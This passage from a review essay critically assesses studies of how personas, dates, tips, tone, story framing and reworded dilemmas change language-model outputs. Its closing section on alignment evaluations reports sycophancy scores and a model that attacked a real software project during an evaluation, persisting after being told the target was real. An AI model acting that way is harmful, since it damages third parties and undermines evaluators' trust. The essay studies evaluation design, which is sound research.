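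Answers were compared using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the probability in one set of ratings has to move to turn it into another. A distance of 1 is equivalent to moving every rating one step on the scale. For the Big Five questionnaire, two prompts with the same persona and supposedly the same meaning gave answers 0.5 to 1.05 steps apart on average, depending on the model. In most models, changes to the instruction and the option labels shifted answers more than rewording the persona or the item did.

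The researchers then calculated an "artifact share" for each item:

artifact share = (variation explained by the four incidental parts) / (that variation + variation explained by the choice of persona)

Even in the 14-billion-parameter models, the artifact share exceeded 50% for some items, which the paper interprets as incidental wording outweighing the persona. But the formula compares four incidental parts of the prompt with one persona. If all five mattered equally, the artifact share would be 80%, so a figure just over 50% means the persona mattered more than the average incidental part.

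The choice of personas also keeps their share low. One persona is a 28-year-old who likes photography, yoga and late-night coding, which reveals little about traits such as her agreeableness. The paraphrases aren't always equivalent, either. In the original, the woman puts off reviewing her finances, but in one paraphrase she has "financial struggles" and is under economic pressure.

Schwager and colleagues are right that option labels can distort a personality score, and the results from their models are a strong reason to vary the labels. The finding doesn't transfer to personas made of extreme adjectives, which can move a score across almost the whole scale.

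### Demographic personas

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found that persona variables such as age, sex and education explain less than 10% of the variance in how people annotate texts in most of the subjective datasets they examined. People with the same demographic profile often disagree, so even a perfect simulation based on that profile would predict an individual's answer poorly.

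This doesn't rule out simulating groups. Suppose two groups of equal size give average ratings of 3.0 and 3.2, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Group membership then explains only 1% of the variance, but a large survey would still detect the difference, and a good simulation should reproduce it.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied whether a persona effect measured in one situation is any guide to another. They tested 57 attributes, including demographics, values, health and daily habits, on seven pairs of open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Every question offered two answers, A and B, and the effect of an attribute was

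effect = log[p(A) / p(B)] with one value of the attribute − log[p(A) / p(B)] with another

For example, if a model chooses A 60% of the time when the persona likes risk and 50% of the time when the persona avoids it, the effect is 0.41 in log-odds.

The researchers used multipliers to describe how effects change between two situations. The simplest description uses a single multiplier, which makes every effect stronger or weaker by the same proportion. A more detailed one uses a separate multiplier for each combination of attribute and type of task, 171 in all. They fitted both to 181 questions and used them to predict the answers to 45 new ones.

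In the model OLMo-3, training strengthened the effects for 157 of the 171 combinations but weakened the effect of gender in all three types of task. The separate multipliers predicted results on the new questions significantly better than the single one in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, though the improvement was modest. So the effects have a pattern that extends to new questions within a model.

The pattern did not extend well to other models. Zhou and colleagues used the multipliers from one pair of models to predict results for another pair, allowing one overall adjustment of strength. These predictions were worse than those from a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases, and significantly worse in 29 of those. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but produced no significant gains.

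Rewording the prompt also made the old multipliers less accurate. In all six model pairs tested, new multipliers fitted to the reworded prompt predicted answers significantly better than the old ones with an overall adjustment. In three pairs, the old pattern of which attributes mattered most predicted answers worse than a single multiplier for all attributes. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt did less harm, and the old pattern remained useful in four of the six pairs.

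Zhou and colleagues would have missed this if they had looked only at the raw similarity scores between the old and new multipliers, which were 0.97 to 0.99. Those scores are high whenever all the multipliers are close to the same positive number. For example, if three attributes have multipliers of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 with one wording and 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 with another, the similarity is 0.998, but after subtracting the average from each set, the correlation is −0.5. When Zhou and colleagues subtracted the averages, their scores fell to between 0.15 and 0.63.

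The effects also shrank when the persona became more realistic. In models without assistant training, a trait inserted into a full biographical profile had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. The experiment can't show whether the other details changed the trait's meaning or whether one sentence has less influence in a long prompt. Either way, an effect measured with a one-line persona is a poor estimate of the effect in a detailed simulation.

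### Do the answers match real groups?

Zhou and colleagues compared some of the models with US survey data. They checked whether a model got the direction of the difference between two groups right, such as whether older people were more likely than younger people to agree with a statement. The models were right in 57% to 70% of cases, while guessing would give 50%. Two random halves of the human respondents agreed with each other 95% of the time, so noise in the surveys can't explain the models' poor performance.

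In six of eight comparisons, the version of a model that reacted more strongly to personas was further from the human answers. That version was always the one with assistant training, so sensitivity to personas may not be the cause. Much of the error came from overconfidence. When the researchers used human answers to choose a temperature that softened each model's probabilities, the extra error from picking the more sensitive version almost disappeared. Choosing the temperature with 32 survey questions worked nearly as well as with 84. But softening the probabilities can't correct a difference between groups that is in the wrong direction, because it doesn't change the order of the groups.

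These results seem much worse than those of Crainic and colleagues, whose simulated Democrats and Republicans usually differed in the right direction. Party is probably an easy case, since it predicts opinions on gun control much better than age or sex predicts most opinions, and the models' training text discusses party positions constantly. Even so, the models typically exaggerated the gap between the parties. A simulation can therefore reproduce a well-known stereotype but be unreliable about the smaller differences that a researcher would need a survey to discover.

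Zhou and colleagues tested only small models and used forced-choice questions. Larger models may do better, but researchers would need human answers to similar questions to find out.

### Grading the three claims

**The claim that an expert role improves accuracy is poorly supported.** Tests with many roles and several generations of models have found no reliable gain, although a gain of a point or so in a particular model remains possible. There is better evidence that a persona telling a model to be ignorant or careless can make it much less accurate, though the size of the drop varies greatly between models.

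**The evidence that a persona changes style, values or reported personality is strong for the direction of the change but weak for its size.** In many models, strong, explicit personas move questionnaire scores the way their descriptions imply. The size of the change depends on the other words in the prompt, the option labels and the order of the questions. There is little evidence that the prompt creates a stable disposition that governs unrelated tasks, because a model that was only following the description would produce most of the same results.

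**Evidence that a demographic persona reproduces a group's answers is weak in general.** It is strongest for the direction of large, familiar differences, such as those between political parties. For other groups, small models predict the direction of differences only somewhat better than guessing, and the predicted sizes need correcting against human data. Predictions about individuals have the least support because the attributes in a typical persona explain little of what people say.

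## How well findings about framing, tone and incentives hold up

Many users believe that a chatbot gives better answers if they offer it a tip, threaten it, flatter it or insult it. None of these changes the question, so the right answer should stay the same. Some of the claims began on social media with a single prompt, and researchers have since tested several of them on hundreds of questions.

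### The winter slump

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and was telling them to finish tasks themselves. According to Science Times (2023), OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November. Some users suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December.

The developer Rob Lynch then posted a test, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Lynch gave GPT-4 Turbo one coding task, with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December, and collected 477 replies for each month. The average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of 5% with a p-value of about 0.0000002. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* repeated the 5% figure but described the winter explanation as unproven.

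The researcher Ian Arawjo could not reproduce the result with 240 replies. He also objected to Lynch's use of a t-test because the reply lengths were not normally distributed. That objection is weak, because a t-test of averages works well with samples this large unless the data are extremely skewed. The failed replication matters more. Lynch's figures imply a standard error of about 41, so if the difference was real, a rerun with 240 replies per month had about a 96% chance of finding it (74% if 240 was the total for both months).

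Even a successful replication would have covered only one task and two months. Without testing other months, researchers could not tell whether December in particular alters the reply or whether any change of date does.

Later work suggests that changing the date has much the same effect as any other small edit. *Dating the Model* (2026) tested nine models on six datasets, varying the date that services insert into the system prompt without the user's knowledge. Accuracy varied by up to 14% in mathematics, but typical differences were far smaller. In one comparison, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of the average accuracy, the same as across six rewordings of the system prompt.

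*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) covers all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026. In one small Llama model, January dates shifted the output probabilities five times as much as the median date did, and December dates about twice as much. The baseline date was in July, so distance from July might explain the pattern, as might the December 2023 training cutoff stated in the model's template. None of the dates that shifted the output most had a significant effect on accuracy. But each test used 96 questions, and at least six answers would have had to change, all in the same direction, to reach significance, so no measured change of less than 6 percentage points could have been significant.

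These results concern accuracy, so they don't directly test Lynch's claim about length. They do show that a difference between two dates can have causes other than holidays.

### Tips and politeness

The claim about tips also spread through a social media post. To test it, *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) added "I'm going to tip $1 for a perfect response!" to prompts for GPT-3.5 and three Llama 2 models, then raised the offer to $10, $100 and $1,000. Varying the amount is useful because a model that responds to the incentive should respond more to a larger one. If $1 works as well as $1,000, something else in the sentence is probably responsible, such as the request for a perfect response. The control sentence, "I won't tip by the way", lacks that request, so it differs from the offers in two ways.

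Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested politeness in *Prompting Science Report 1* by comparing "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 198 graduate-level science questions and ran each prompt 100 times per question. They counted how many questions each model answered correctly in all 100 runs, in at least 90, and in at least 51.

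Only one of the six comparisons between the two prompts was significant. When the prompt said "please", the share of questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly in most runs was about 6 percentage points higher (p = 0.006). This difference would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for six tests, but not for all 36 comparisons of prompts in the report. GPT-4o tended to do worse with "please", though not significantly.

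On individual questions, however, the differences between prompts could be large. GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with one of the prompts, and another question 63 points more often with the other prompt. Of the 20 largest shifts, 17 would remain significant after correction for testing 198 questions, assuming that the 100 replies are independent.

These shifts largely cancel, so the average effect is close to zero. The ten largest in one direction add up to 3.2 questions and the ten largest in the other to 4.0, so together they change the average over 198 questions by 0.4 points. The same group later tested tips and threats and again found little average effect but large shifts on single questions.

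Meincke and colleagues used one polite sentence and one commanding one, so their results do not show that politeness itself helps with some questions and commands help with others. A neutral paraphrase might have changed performance on the same questions just as much. A user also cannot exploit these shifts without knowing in advance which prompt suits which question.

The instruction about answer format had a clearer effect. When it was removed, the share of questions that the models answered correctly in every run fell by 9 to 12 percentage points, but the share they answered correctly in most runs did not change significantly. Whether formatting matters therefore depends on how much consistency the user needs.

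### Rudeness, threats and flattery

*Mind Your Tone* found that GPT-4o was more accurate with rude prompts. In February 2026 the same researchers repeated the test with the same 50 questions.

| Tone | Original test | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

Neutral prompts significantly outscored very polite ones in the original test (p = 0.002), but the rerun found a significant difference in the opposite direction (p = 0.02). OpenAI may have changed the model in between, but the statistical test is a problem either way. The researchers compared total scores from ten runs of the same 50 questions, so their p-values show only whether those questions would give a similar result again. The original gap of 4 points amounts to two questions. If two answers improved and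 none got worse, a sign test that treats the questions as the sample gives a p-value of 0.5.

The follow-up, also called *Mind Your Tone*, added a larger test with 570 questions from 57 subjects. It also added flattery and threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you."

| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
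| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 72.6% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |

The results for Flash Lite are the most convincing. It gave nearly the same answers on every run, so the researchers used a test that treats questions as the sample. The drops with flattery, threats and extreme rudeness were significant after correction. For the other models, they again compared scores from ten runs. GPT-5-nano's 11-point drop is too large to dismiss for that reason, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's 1.3-point gain from threats amounts to only seven or eight questions and might disappear with new questions.

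As with the drug prompts, refusals and other unreadable replies may account for some of the drops, but the published tables don't show how many there were. The researchers suggest that hostile prompts divert GPT-5-nano's reasoning towards safety checks, but call this explanation speculative. The prompts also differ in more than tone. The flattering ones are several sentences long, the neutral one adds nothing, and one of the rude ones includes the instruction "Try to focus".

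The larger test also corrects the impression that tone doesn't affect GPT-5-nano. The model scored above 99% on the original 50 questions whatever the tone, because they were too easy to reveal an effect.

The claim that emotional appeals improve language models' performance goes back at least to a 2023 paper, *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. None of the four models tested here scored significantly higher with flattery than with a neutral prompt, so these results don't support the claim, though flattery is only one kind of emotional appeal.

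*Does Tone Change the Answer?* used 1,446 questions and treated them as the sample, which makes its results easier to trust. Four of its 54 comparisons within single subjects were significant, when chance alone would produce about three. The best evidence of an effect comes from the three humanities subjects pooled together, where Llama 4 Scout scored 1.9 points lower with a very rude prompt than with a neutral one (interval 0.7 to 3.1). But the study used the same rude sentence throughout, "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", taken from *Mind Your Tone*, so even this result doesn't show that rudeness in general lowers scores.

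### The same puzzle in a different story

Framing can also change the story around a task. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three text games in which a model investigates a disease outbreak on an island, a computer fault in a company or a diamond theft in a mansion. Each game has four stages, six locations and seven scenarios. At each turn the model chooses whether to read a document, talk to someone, run a test or move elsewhere. It can use each source only once per stage, and only its last answer carries over to the next stage.

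Three models played the games with ten personas, for 1,890 sessions in total. The table gives the average share of GPT-4o's actions, leaving out moves.

| Story | Read | Talk | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 24% | 29% | 6% |
| Computer fault | 58% | 6% | 7% |
| Diamond theft | 39% | 18% | 19% |

The other two models followed the same pattern, reading most in the computer story, talking most in the disease story and testing most in the theft story. For these three actions, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation as the persona did. Even when the researchers told GPT-4o to make at least 60% of its actions one type, that type's share varied by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories.

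The names of the actions don't seem to cause the differences between stories. In 21 further sessions, the researchers replaced words such as "talk" with meaningless codes, and the differences persisted or grew. They also predicted that a fourth story, about a kitchen inspector, would produce more talking than the average of the first three. It did (21% against 18%), but the prediction was easy to meet because the computer story pulls the average down.

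The story is less clearly a superficial feature, because it carries information about where answers are likely to be. Real computer faults often leave traces in logs, so it may be sensible for a model to read more in the computer story. The games also differ slightly, since the computer story has five characters to talk to and the others have seven, but that difference is too small to explain a fall in talking from 29% to 6%.

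Wang and colleagues argue that the habits are often correlated with failure and so are not sensible adaptations. But in the computer story, models that read more succeeded more often. In the disease story, more talking was correlated with less success for GPT-4o but more for Llama, and in the theft story, more testing was correlated with less success for two of the three models. Failure could also cause the habits, because an agent that hasn't found the answer may keep talking or testing. Assigning some agents to talk less would be a better check.

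The study also has only one game for each subject, so it can't support a claim about medical stories in general.

### Reworded moral dilemmas

Takemoto asked language models to choose between two outcomes for a self-driving car whose brakes fail. Each outcome kills some people or animals and spares others. Takemoto used the choices to calculate the models' preferences on nine dimensions, such as saving more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and humans over pets. Most models appeared to share people's preferences for saving humans and larger groups.

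Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced the results for Llama 2 7B almost exactly, using 50,000 dilemmas. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the model's preferences reversed.

With the new labels, the model almost always chose (B) when it gave a valid answer. A fixed habit like this should produce no preferences, so Oh and Demberg inspected the program that had generated the dilemmas and found that it had not balanced the options. Where the two groups differed in size, choosing Case 1 saved the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore appear to favour larger groups 75% of the time. The same flaw would make it appear to favour pets over humans about 75% of the time.

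After the researchers balanced the options, two versions of OLMo showed almost no preference on most dimensions. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B still had several consistent preferences, though many differed from those in the original study.

Oh and Demberg then tested four open models with 16 versions of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent, yet it gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6% of dilemmas. This figure exaggerates the inconsistency, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and their answers could vary even with an identical prompt. A model with an 88% chance of choosing its preferred option each time would give the same answer in 16 independent runs only 13% of the time.

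Changing the symbols that separate parts of the prompt altered about 11% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices, so chance probably alters no more than that share. Swapping the two case labels altered 37%, which is strong evidence that the labels affected the model's choices.

The researchers conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a model that finds two options almost equally good could reason well and still choose based on a label, especially when it has to answer in one word. The evidence does show that the original preferences of Llama 2 7B were largely an artefact of unbalanced options. Testing more dilemmas from the same program would not have revealed this, however many were added.

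### Rewording alignment evaluations

Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as people want, for example by being honest. In 2026, a small team spent five days testing whether rewording the prompts changes the results. They tried 26 variations of seven prompts on 14 models and scored honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

The team described their data as noisy and found no consistent pattern across tests and models. Presenting a situation as hypothetical did consistently raise sycophancy scores, mostly in less capable models. The team acknowledged that this was one striking result among dozens of possible ones. A hypothetical question may also deserve a different answer.

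The pilot was too small to show that rewording has no effect. It collected four replies to each variation, and the average of four yes-or-no scores has a standard error of up to 25 percentage points. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1, which left little room for movement. The pilot is a good reason to include paraphrases in alignment evaluations, but it doesn't support a claim about any particular kind of wording.

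Telling a model that it is being tested raises a further problem, because it changes the information in the prompt as well as the framing. Deleting a stranger's files harms someone, while deleting files in a simulation does not. Learning which situation it is in should therefore sometimes change what the model does, unlike a paraphrase, so a difference in behavior may be reasonable.

A harmless rewording should leave a model's behaviour unchanged, but a null result is worrying when the prompt adds information that should change it. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on a model that had attacked a real software project during an evaluation. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This should have made the model stop, but the rate of attacks did not fall.

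If a model attacks a target after being told it is real, it may not have believed the statement, or it may have believed it and attacked anyway. Asking the model in the same context whether it thinks the target is real would help separate these explanations. The tester should also compare the statement with several paraphrases of it and with a placebo sentence. Any difference in behavior between the statement and its paraphrases would come from wording, since they contain the same information.

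### Averages, single questions and agents

Fairly good evidence indicates that ordinary politeness and mild rudeness have little effect on average accuracy, usually no more than a couple of points in the models tested. Threats and heavy flattery can lower some small models' scores by much more, though refusals may explain part of the drop. There is very little evidence that threats or insults reliably improve answers, and even less for the claim about December.

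There is strong evidence that small changes to a prompt can alter a model's answer to a single question or dilemma. Few studies compare these changes with a neutral paraphrase, so it is rarely clear that tone or framing is the reason. Nobody has shown how to predict which answers will change, or in which direction.

Good evidence shows that the story around a task can change which actions a model takes as an agent, at least in the few games tested. Whether the change is a mistake depends on what information the story contains about the task. There is still too little evidence for a general claim about how rewording affects harmful behaviour, and an evaluation that uses a single wording can't show how much its result depends on that wording.
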